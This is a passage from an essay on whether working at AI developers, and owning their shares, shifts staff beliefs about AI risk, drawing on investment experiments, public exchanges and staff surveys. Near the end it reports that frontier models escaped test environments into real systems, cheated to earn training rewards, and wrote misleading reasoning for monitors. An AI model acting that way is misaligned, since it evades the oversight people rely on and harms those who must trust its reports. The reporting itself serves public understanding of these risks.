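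Jha and Shayo conclude that owning the assets changed people's views on peace. Participants with assets became more willing to accept a two-state solution and specific, difficult concessions. They also predicted that a peace agreement would do more for Israel's economy, especially if they disliked taking risks. They followed financial news more and were somewhat more likely to see the economy, rather than security, as the central issue of the election. The effect on voting intentions was still present a year later.

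This suggests that the assets worked mainly through learning and attention, though Jha and Shayo call this part of their analysis exploratory because some of the groups were small. Their test rules out people voting to raise the price of shares they still held, but not wishful thinking. Someone who spends a month hoping prices will rise may come to think well of whatever would raise them, and may keep that opinion after selling.

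It is also unclear whether these voters' beliefs drifted. A voter who learned that peace would help the economy may have learned something true. But the experiment gave her a reason to study the economic cost of conflict and no similar reason to study the security risks of concessions. If she did not allow for that imbalance, her opinion probably moved further than the evidence justified.

### English adults who invested for six weeks

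In a later experiment on economic values, Margalit and Shayo recruited 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in the stock market, and gave them money to invest over six weeks (*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, 2020). Investing in shares made participants more right-leaning on questions such as merit and personal responsibility, according to the abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *How equity ownership shapes values* (2020). An early version of the paper (Margalit and Shayo, 2017) also reports more support for privatizing national insurance, the British system that pays for state pensions and some benefits.

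Self-interest is again a poor explanation, because someone who invests for six weeks gains very little from a privatized pension system. Learning about the economy is a weaker explanation here than in Israel, because six weeks of share prices can hardly show whether successful people deserve their success. Perhaps people became more comfortable with markets as they used them, much as Gusterson became more comfortable with nuclear weapons by living among the people who designed them.

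Neither experiment asked people how dangerous a company was while they owned its shares, and the stakes were tiny compared with an AI company employee's. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic's employees have pledged about $23 billion of their shares to charity. About half the staff take part in the donation programme, and *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts the total staff at 5,300. The average pledge among participants is nearly $9 million, although a small number of early employees probably account for much of the total. Self-interest could have a large effect on beliefs when $9 million is at stake, even if it has no visible effect at $100.

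### The dispute over Carlsmith's shares

In the autumn of 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its AI model, Claude, should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this kind of technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he recognized that the shares might still distort his incentives.

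A reader whom Carlsmith addressed as Adam asked him why he was taking shares at all. The reader thought people who assess a model should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith had said he already owned shares in other AI companies, but the reader thought shares in his own employer were a much more serious conflict of interest, because employees have more influence over their own company's value.

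The financial conflict of interest is greatest for the people whose judgement the company is most likely to act on, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the safety researcher owns shares worth $5 million, and a delay to the next model would lower the share price by 4%, costing her $200,000. If her report has an even chance of causing the delay, she loses $100,000 on average by writing it. An engineer with the same shares, whose objection has one chance in a thousand of causing the delay, loses only $200 on average.

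Adam Scholl, who may be the same reader, raised a similar concern about Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president. In an exchange collected in *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he was doing anything about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares, that this was her decision, and that the shares carried important voting rights. Someone who joined a company to influence it may therefore have to give up some of that influence to remove the conflict of interest.

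Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who has worked on pretraining AI models, commented on Carlsmith's post that he owns shares in the company but did not think they affected his judgement much. He could hardly remember thinking about them when he argued inside the company for something that would cost it money. He added that if the shares had much influence on him, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes.

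Thomas did not claim to be unbiased. He thought he was under much more pressure from his friends and colleagues, from having a secure, high-status job and from the appeal of being in the know. He guessed that living in Berkeley rather than San Francisco has at least ten times as much effect on a person's view of these questions as owning shares does, presumably because it affects whom she spends her time with. (Carlsmith, too, had worried that his new colleagues would influence his beliefs.)

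Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. Thomas agreed that outsiders had reason to worry about this but remained confident about his own case. His point about taxes is better evidence than his memory because it concerns what he does, but it mainly shows that he doesn't go out of his way to make money. He could still find a reassuring safety result slightly easier to believe than a worrying one.

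### Which of these claims the experiments support

Jha and Shayo's results support the reader who doubted Thomas's introspection. Their participants changed their votes after owning at most about $100 of assets, and did not connect the political surveys with the investments. Nobody asked them whether they had noticed a change, but few would probably have named a small portfolio as the reason for their vote. The forensic experts who favoured the side they thought had hired them did not recognize their own bias.

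But the same results partly support Thomas on money. If self-interest had been the main cause, people who still owned assets on election day should have changed their votes the most. If attention was the cause, owning very few shares could still affect someone, and selling them might not reverse the change.

The effect then depends on what the shares lead an employee to pay attention to. An Israeli who followed share prices had reason to think about the harm that conflict does, because conflict lowered those prices. An AI company's share price reflects harm to the public only to the extent that investors expect the harm to cost the company money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The price may also fall when the company delays a release or a government proposes stricter safety rules. An employee who watches the price every day could therefore learn to see safety measures as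 bad news without thinking about her own wealth.

The experiments did not test Thomas's main claim, that colleagues influence beliefs more than shares do. He may be right, since the foremen and the weapons scientists changed their views without owning shares. But one reader of the exchange sensibly pointed out that a stronger influence from colleagues is no reason to accept a second one from shares. An employee can sell her shares and also plan to keep in touch with people who disagree with her colleagues.

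### Why Carlsmith accepted them for now

In a reply to the first reader, Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his judgement, and that even if it did not, what was best for him as a shareholder might not be best for the world. He added that a large cash salary could have similar effects, because an employee may avoid making trouble to keep it.

However, he was not willing to turn down that much money casually. He could give some of it to charity, and he wanted security, the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the shares for now, assuming he stayed long enough to earn them, and to sell or give them up later if he came to think he should.

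By then he will know more about his influence at the company, but he will also have more to give up and will have spent longer with colleagues who kept their own shares. Putting off the decision helps only if he is likely to act on what he learns, as with the researcher who waits to see if her company restores its promise. A written rule would make that more likely, such as a rule that he will sell his shares if he ever has the final say on whether a model is safe to release.

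Carlsmith also considered what companies should do. If only safety staff had to refuse shares, they would earn much less than colleagues who make the models more capable, and some researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on capabilities instead. A company could avoid this by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. They would then lose nothing if the share price fell, but they would still have a well-paid job to protect.

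Thomas thought Carlsmith might have done better to refuse the shares so that outsiders could trust him more easily. Others pointed out that a shareholder's warning can be especially convincing because it goes against her own interest. Such a warning is probably most convincing inside the company, where she can tell colleagues that she would lose money along with them. Many outsiders already suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, so they may not believe that a warning goes against her interest.

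### Giving the shares to charity

Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, and Anthropic adds shares of its own. According to Thomas, the company gives three shares for each one that relatively early employees pledge, and matches pledges of up to half their shares. For later employees, it gives one share for each one pledged, and matches pledges of up to a quarter of their shares.

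The table shows what this does for two employees who each start with shares worth 100 and pledge the maximum.

| | No pledge | Early employee | Later employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value she keeps | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| Value charities receive | 0 | 200 | 50 |
| Her loss if the price falls by 10% | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Charities' loss if the price falls by 10% | 0 | 20 | 5 |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal loss, but the charities she has chosen now lose four times as much as she does. How much she wants the price to rise depends on *w*, the value she places on a dollar for those charities compared with a dollar for herself:

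her interest in the share price = value she keeps + *w* × value charities receive

For the early employee, this is 50 + 200*w*, which is more than the original 100 if *w* is above 0.25. For the later employee, it is 75 + 50*w*, which is more than 100 if *w* is above 0.5. An employee who cares a lot about her charities therefore has more reason to want the company to succeed after pledging than before. She may also find this motive harder to distrust, because she can tell herself that a higher share price will save lives.

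Thomas made the related argument that his colleagues want to support much the same causes as he does and together own far more shares. He estimated that even if he owned no shares, he would have 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This is a fair reason to think that giving up his shares would change little, but it also means the total pressure on him is much greater than the pressure from his own shares alone.

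If he is right, many people outside the company are under the same pressure. Pollard reports that charities are preparing for donations from Anthropic's staff, and that some observers expect those linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations, to gain the most. A critic of AI companies who works for such a charity, or hopes for a grant from one, may also benefit from a high share price. Carlsmith's former employer was exposed to this pressure too, because Dustin Moskovitz, one of its two main donors, invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally.

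### After the November 2026 listing

Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. Two trading days later they closed at $87.64. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the first close had lost about $490,000 on paper by then.

Before the listing, employees could sell shares only occasionally and had no daily market price to watch. They now have a daily price, but most still cannot sell. Canelakes explains that a lock-up of up to 180 days applies to most holders and one of up to 365 days applies to the seven founders, though some of the founders' shares are released sooner. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Until then, an employee who wants to reduce her conflict of interest has few ways to do it.

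In the spring she will be able to sell her shares and spread the money across other industries. Employees who worry about the conflict will then be able to reduce it easily, so keeping a large holding will be more clearly a choice. According to Festinger's theory, they could then feel a need to justify that choice, although the large replication of the essay experiment found no sign that people change their minds more when they choose freely.

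Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, which would leave them with about $28 billion in total. The company's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, so for now they reduce the founders' financial interest only to the extent that the founders intend to honour them.

Anthropic has tried to protect some decisions from this kind of interest. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board, with trustees who are meant to be "financially disinterested". The company evidently accepts that owning its shares could affect someone's judgement. But the trustees and directors rely on staff for much of their information about a model, and most of those staff are likely to own shares.

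The listing may also change who applies. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that Anthropic has sometimes found it hard to stay focused on safety while hiring thousands of people. Her sources were three former employees and two others who know the company well. If the company's success attracts recruits who care more about money and less about the danger, employees will become less worried on average even if nobody's beliefs change.

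Researchers could use the end of the lock-up to learn more by comparing people hired for similar jobs a few weeks before and a few weeks after a jump in the company's value. The two groups would have almost the same experience of the company but very different amounts of money in its shares. If money is what changes beliefs, the earlier group should become less worried about the risks, and the gap between the groups should shrink after they sell. If the shares work as they seem to have worked in Israel, the gap could still be there a year later. Simply comparing employees who sell with those who don't could mislead, because the most worried may sell first, which would make owning shares look reassuring even if it had no effect.

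## What is known about safety researchers at AI companies

Critics who expect safety researchers to change after joining an AI company cite money, new friends, prestige and years spent on the company's problems. Until recently, both sides of this debate had little evidence beyond analogies and personal impressions.

### Predictions of capture

One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, expected that working at AI companies would change safety researchers' values before they had a chance to help, and predicted that, "generously", one in ten would succeed there. The contributor had earlier studied whether people who care about wild animals should take jobs at American government agencies and wait for a chance to help. After some interviews and a few historical cases, the contributor decided against the idea, partly because working at an agency would probably change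 people's values before that chance came.

To succeed in this sense, a researcher has to keep her purpose and also get to act on it. Someone who kept every belief she arrived with but never influenced a decision would count as a failure, so the figure is not quite a prediction that nine in ten would drift. It was also a guess. Someone replied that probably far more than a tenth of the effective altruists who had taken well-paid jobs in order to donate had kept their values, but this person had no data either. The same person granted that a finance firm's goals are only unrelated to a donor's, whereas an AI company's plans may conflict with a safety researcher's.

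The success rate matters a lot to anyone who recommends these jobs. If one researcher in ten succeeds and the others each do some harm by making the company stronger, the one who succeeds has to do enough good to outweigh the harm done by the other nine. If half succeed, each success only has to outweigh one failure.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, made a more sweeping prediction in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). She told people at frontier AI companies to quit. She thought one idealistic recruit had no chance of influencing a company of 1,000 people with investors to satisfy, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way". She added that nobody would choose such a job to gain influence unless the industry had already weakened their judgement.

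That last claim makes Elmore's prediction hard to test. If researchers' beliefs change after they join a company, she can call it corruption, and if their beliefs don't change, she can say the change came earlier. An earlier change, perhaps through friends in the industry, would be selection at hire rather than belief drift, and turning down the job would not undo it.

When other readers questioned her, Elmore put more weight on silence than on belief. She thinks the real harm is that people stop speaking about the danger because they have signed a confidentiality agreement, want an AI company to hire them one day, or defer to friends who work at one. Much of this guarded speech comes from people who have never worked at an AI company. In 2016 Elmore herself thought that, on balance, safety-minded people should join OpenAI, but she gave up that view around the time ChatGPT appeared.

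Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the idea that corruption is inevitable did not match his impression of the people involved, and that working at a developer can make someone better informed and more credible to the public. Another reader, Jason, suspected that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will sway them. He also suspected that nearly everyone expects to influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of a whole group because the total influence exerted must equal the total received.

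Several defenders of safety jobs at AI companies point out that influence runs both ways, but a newcomer still changes far more than any one colleague does. Suppose a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% joins 99 people who all say 8%. If everyone moves halfway to the group average of 8.12%, she falls to about 14% and each colleague rises to 8.06%. Her drop of about six points equals their combined rise, but each colleague's change is too small to notice.

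Her estimate would fall less if more of her colleagues had started with the same one. If 30 of the 100 had started at 20%, the average would be 11.6% and her estimate would fall only to about 16%. Carlsmith and others worry that too many safety researchers work at Anthropic, but having so many there probably makes each one's views harder to change.

The forum contributor who predicted one success in ten also argued that emphasis on technical safety research only benefits the companies. Another reader answered that an incentive to believe something doesn't make it false. If staff would praise technical research whether or not it works, an outsider shouldn't change her opinion because of their praise. She would have to ask people without that incentive, and the reader thought experts outside the companies were divided.

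Jason listed some precautions for people who take these jobs anyway. They could plan how to check whether they have changed, live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and say publicly what would make them reconsider and what would make them leave.

### What Carlsmith put on record

Carlsmith took some of these precautions when he announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025. He thought the company might be an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they readily absorb the beliefs of those around them. He felt lucky to have worked out and published his main views on AI before joining, and he planned to stay in touch with people who had different views. But he would not rule out moving toward his colleagues' views, because he did not see a strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions.

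His announcement covers all three beliefs that bear on such a decision. His estimate of the danger was in double digits, and he thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing humanity's extinction or loss of control, or playing an important part in it. As for safeguards, he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Spending much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could see had made him more pessimistic. He thought Anthropic's participation probably did more good than harm, since he felt worse about the world when he imagined it without the company, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked.

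He also said he was substantially more worried than his typical future colleague at Anthropic about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Drift toward the company's view would make him less worried, so readers can look for that change.

A small change would be hard to detect, because "double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%. Someone whose estimate fell from 40% to 12% could still use the same words. Carlsmith also wrote the announcement after he had decided to join. Like the nurses who settled on a hospital weeks before they accepted its offer, he may already have begun to think more highly of his choice. If so, his opinion of the company's value is the belief most likely to have changed.

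However, he depends on that belief less than most employees would. He said it would not settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good at an organization that does harm overall. Someone who accepts this has less need to talk himself into approving of his employer, but more need to believe in his own project. Whether one person's work on an AI model's character reduces the danger is at least as hard to check as the employer's overall effect.

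Carlsmith also tried to limit how much the job would make him guard what he says. He and Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He can publish anything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he keeps the communications staff informed. If he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He admitted that social pressure and being busy could still affect what he says.

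### Dated estimates from two researchers

In 2021, while at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith had already given a "highly-unstable" estimate of about 5% in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has given several figures since he joined the company, including some in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay that looks back at a presentation from early 2024.

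| Who and when | Employer at the time | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Open Philanthropy | About 5% that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 |
| Carlsmith, November 2025 | Between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic | "Double-digit" chance that AI destroys humanity's future, with no date |
| Hubinger, early 2024 | Anthropic | Chance that each of three possible causes of misalignment proves catastrophic: 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25% |
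| Hubinger, November 2025 | Anthropic | 1–5% for the cause he had put at 5–10%, with no new figures for the other two |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Anthropic | More than 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years |

None of this measures the effect of joining a developer, because Carlsmith gave both of his estimates before joining Anthropic and Hubinger gave all of his after joining. Carlsmith's estimate seems to have at least doubled while he worked for a charitable funder, though his two estimates answered different questions. If he had joined an AI company in 2021 and reported the same figures, people might have attributed the rise to the company.

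Hubinger's figures concern different events, so a careless reader could find drift in them where there may be none. If the three causes he discussed in 2024 were independent, the chance that at least one would prove catastrophic was somewhere between 32% and 43%:

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 32%

1 − 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 43%

In 2026 he said "more than 10%", which may not be the steep fall it appears to be, because a catastrophic problem need not kill everyone or happen within ten years. "More than 10%" is also only a lower limit, so he could have said it while believing 35%.

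His one clear revision concerns pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 he thought there was a 5–10% chance that enough pretraining by itself would make a model catastrophically misaligned. By late 2025 models had grown much larger and this had not happened, so he lowered the figure to 1–5%. A drop from 7.5% to 3%, the midpoints of those ranges, requires evidence that is about 2.6 times as likely if the problem is not real as if it is.

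Hubinger's change of view looks more like learning than drift. He gave a reason that anyone can examine, and he and his co-authors had already argued in early 2023 that pretraining alone was unlikely to cause the problem. One reader disputed his reason, objecting that companies no longer train models purely on prediction during pretraining. Outsiders can weigh that objection without confidential information.

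Hubinger did not become less worried about the causes he had rated as more likely. One is that further trial-and-error training will lead models to take on misaligned personas, or characters. Companies have seen this happen, but so far only in forms that people can easily detect. He considered training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, the most dangerous possibility, because an AI system that does such tasks well has reason to acquire money and power. He thought companies had barely begun that kind of training, so the absence of disaster was little evidence that it was safe.

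He wrote the essay for colleagues at Anthropic and published a version about a month later. In it, he said that current models were "pretty well aligned" but that the hard part was still to come. An employee who hid his worries at work would not have written it, so any optimism in it probably doesn't come from guarded speech.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a similar mix of views from Jan Leike, another safety researcher at Anthropic, who said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, also expects much to break down once models far exceed human ability. The insiders and the outsider agree that some parts of the problem have proved easier and that the hardest part is untouched. Shared evidence explains this agreement better than where they work does.

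### What Anthropic's staff expect from AI

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

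*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. When the economists entered the answers into an economic model, the typical staff member's answers implied growth of 17.1% in American output in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the typical member of the public.

These questions measure how capable people expect AI to become. That expectation is not one of the three beliefs, but it affects all of them. Someone who expects very capable AI within four years might be more worried than average or more hopeful. If recruits pick up this expectation from colleagues, it could raise their estimate of the danger.

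Selection at hire probably accounts for much of the gap. Someone who thinks AI will soon stop improving is unlikely to apply to Anthropic. The company has also grown so fast that many of its staff have had little time to change. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an investor's estimate that the median employee has been there for about nine months. Suppose that is right, that the survey represented all staff, and that recent recruits still held the public's views. Then even if every longer-serving employee had expected a Nobel-level discovery, the overall figure would have been only about 70%:

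(39% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 69.5%

For the figure to reach 91%, at least 82% of the recent recruits must also have expected one. They either held that belief when they joined or formed it within months.

An employer can influence people's beliefs before their first day at work. In late 2022, Ivan Vendrov was leaning towards a short contract at OpenAI when he had lunch at Anthropic's office. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls telling a co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov, writing from memory about four years later, thinks he decided to join at that moment. He doesn't say whether the argument persuaded him or the glimpse of power attracted him. If the conversation did change his mind, a survey on his first day would have recorded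 the new belief as one he brought with him.

Anthropic also tries to influence who joins. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that people are coming for the wrong reasons. A question about money might deter some of them, though a candidate who wants to get rich can easily guess the answer the company wants. If the question works, it will select people who believe in the company's purpose, so staff will approve of Anthropic's role in AI development even if nobody's beliefs change after joining.

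Learning also explains some of the gap. Staff use AI more effectively than most people, or at least think they do. Of Anthropic's staff, 59% said that AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Some staff had probably also seen models the public had not. Within three months of the survey, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but this was in substance what the 91% had predicted, and it came more than three years early.

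A forecast that comes true is a sign of learning rather than drift, but this forecast was about how capable AI would become. Staff could still be wrong about whether their company's safeguards will hold, because people can learn a lot about what models can do without learning how to control them.

In the survey, both Anthropic staff and members of the public who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found that the link was very similar in the two groups. This is a small sign that staff do not simply believe whatever is comfortable. It would be convenient for people who build AI to believe that it can do most people's work without causing them to lose their jobs, but given what they expected AI to do, Anthropic's staff were no more likely than the public to believe this.

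The public is a poor comparison group, however. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, as well as a sample of AI experts, and found the two groups far apart in enthusiasm and predictions. Anthropic's staff would therefore probably have differed from the public wherever they worked. To measure the company's effect, researchers would have to compare its staff with AI researchers at universities. Even then, a single survey would leave the same doubts as the surveys of toxicologists, whose views also varied with their employer.

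Anthropic already surveys its staff, so it could easily gather better evidence by adding questions about all three beliefs and repeating them every year, with an outside body collecting the answers. The 1,334 people who answered in August were about a quarter of the present workforce, so the results would also depend on who chose not to reply.

### People who left OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees' views have often influenced who leaves frontier AI developers. Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some also mentioned personal conflicts. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

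More departures followed in 2024. In May, Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike soon joined Anthropic. Elmore wrote that OpenAI's safety teams had proved expendable in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

Safety researchers do not always come to share their leaders' views, even after years at a developer. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic, lost confidence in OpenAI's safeguards and in the value of its work, but he still thought a careful company should build advanced AI. Moves like his would make average views differ between the two companies' staff even if nobody changed their mind. Someone who surveyed both staffs might then find Anthropic's employees more worried than OpenAI's and wrongly conclude that working at Anthropic makes people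 worry.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, left Anthropic in protest after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that his colleagues saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

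Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building AI.

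Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei seem to agree that the danger is great, and at least Coxon and Hubinger agree that the safeguards are inadequate. They disagree about whether to take part. That dispute is probably about a factual question, whether the world would be in more danger if Anthropic stopped, although paddo concludes that it was never about the facts. Festinger's theory implies that a person's belief about this question would change first.

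Hubinger's high estimate is weak evidence that his views have not changed since he joined, because it matches what his employer's leaders say in public. A recruit who arrived with a low estimate and adopted the company's view would sound like him, and so would one who arrived worried and changed only her opinion of the company. Hubinger's job is also to look for ways AI could go wrong, so if arguing a position strengthens belief in it, his work should keep his estimate high. None of this suggests that he is mistaken. His statement does count strongly against the simple prediction that working at a developer makes people think AI is safe.

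Coxon is harder to explain with dissonance theory. He worked on making models more capable, so he should have felt more pressure than a safety researcher to play down the danger. Perhaps he did so for a time. No estimate from before he joined OpenAI is available, and he may have arrived worried. News available to anyone could also have changed his mind. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), both companies had announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

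His case is also famous because it is unusual. paddo counted 169 million views of his posts within five days. Employees who gradually stop worrying don't announce it, and such a post would not spread if they did. One public resignation among thousands of staff is therefore almost no evidence of how often employees keep or lose their worries.

People who leave are not neutral either. Coxon gave up a well-paid job, and the theory that employees come to think better of a company they chose to join also predicts that people who leave will think worse of it. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps run an organization that sets safety standards for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".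 He may be right, but his career also depends on a belief about whether the companies can be trusted.

Coxon's posts made the first of the three beliefs easier to discuss. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes public alarm on learning that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or far higher. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. They took little risk in saying that AI is dangerous, because the chief executive said much the same. An employee saying that Anthropic should close would be better evidence that staff speak freely.

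### Staff who think their own models are unsafe

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models.

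The sources said that companies train models partly by rewarding success, and that more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Researchers used to check on a model by reading the reasoning it wrote before answering, but the sources said the most advanced models sometimes leave the reasoning out or write a misleading version for whoever is monitoring them.

If these accounts are accurate, the natural explanation is that staff learned things at work that made them less confident in the safeguards. They can run tests on unreleased models, which outsiders can't. If they had just adopted a comfortable view of the safeguards, they should have been slower than others to notice that the safeguards were failing.

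How many employees think this is much less certain. Anonymity makes it easier for sources to be frank, but worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. If one employee in ten thought the models unsafe and was 20 times as likely as a colleague to speak to a reporter, about 69% of the employees the reporter heard from would think so:

(0.1 × 20) ÷ (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%

Sources can also describe what their colleagues believe, but people often get this wrong, as the weapons scientists at Livermore did.

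Several employees told Mills that executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that the companies would put profits first. The companies disputed the implication. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

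A division like this makes it less clear what drifting toward the employer's view would mean, because a new safety researcher will spend most of her week with her own team. If the team is more alarmed than the executives, it could raise her estimate of the danger and lower her confidence in the safeguards. She might still come to believe that Anthropic or OpenAI has to keep competing, since that belief is why her worried colleagues work there.

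## What a foreseen change of mind should do to your view today

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He came to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates sentences that are true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences whose truth also depends on how the world is. Later he noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) recounts that this disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

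Upbringing, schooling and friends affect most of what people believe about politics, religion and morality. If every such influence made a belief irrational, few of these beliefs would be rational. But some influences clearly should worry people. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should stop believing it. Cohen discussed the problem in a book published in 2000 and applied it to his own Marxist upbringing. A reviewer in New Left Review takes him to propose that it is irrational to keep a belief after realizing that a different upbringing would have produced the opposite belief, and calls the proposal strained.

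Cohen discovered the influence on him decades later, but the safety researcher who is about to join an AI developer can anticipate hers. If she expects the job to lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, she has to decide whether that expectation should change her estimate now.

### When the cause of a belief counts against it

Many causes of belief are harmless. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a man who thinks his friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes his belief and is also a good reason for it. Cohen's Oxford education caused his belief without being a reason for it, and Vavova calls such a cause an irrelevant influence. If the researcher at the AI company changes her mind, a test result she has read can be a good reason for the change, but her liking for the colleague who showed it to her is an irrelevant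 influence.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could count herself lucky to have had the upbringing that led her to it. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. Volunteers watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell them that half the videos contained hidden images that made viewers find the data convincing, but won't say who saw which version. A volunteer can't reasonably conclude that she saw the video without hidden images because pet therapy works and she believes it does. She would be relying on the same reading of the data that the experimenters have just given her reason to doubt.

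Another answer is that the same evidence can allow more than one reasonable conclusion, so Oxford and Harvard philosophers might all have been rational. Vavova replies that a person can still break her own standards without noticing. For example, the researcher might arrive believing that only outside testing can show a safeguard works, then accept an internal test as proof a year later.

White argued that Cohen's worry really comes from disagreement, since equally able people had heard the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. On this view, how Cohen came by his belief adds no further reason for doubt. Vavova objected that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, a person who found out would have reason to doubt it even though nobody disagreed. Her objection matters at a company where most people share the leaders' view, because a new employee may meet very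 little disagreement that would prompt her to question that view.

White also warned against requiring people to prove their own reliability before they trust their beliefs. Nobody can do that without using the reasoning in question, so the requirement would lead to doubt about everything. Vavova therefore proposes a weaker rule, that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments that led them to it.

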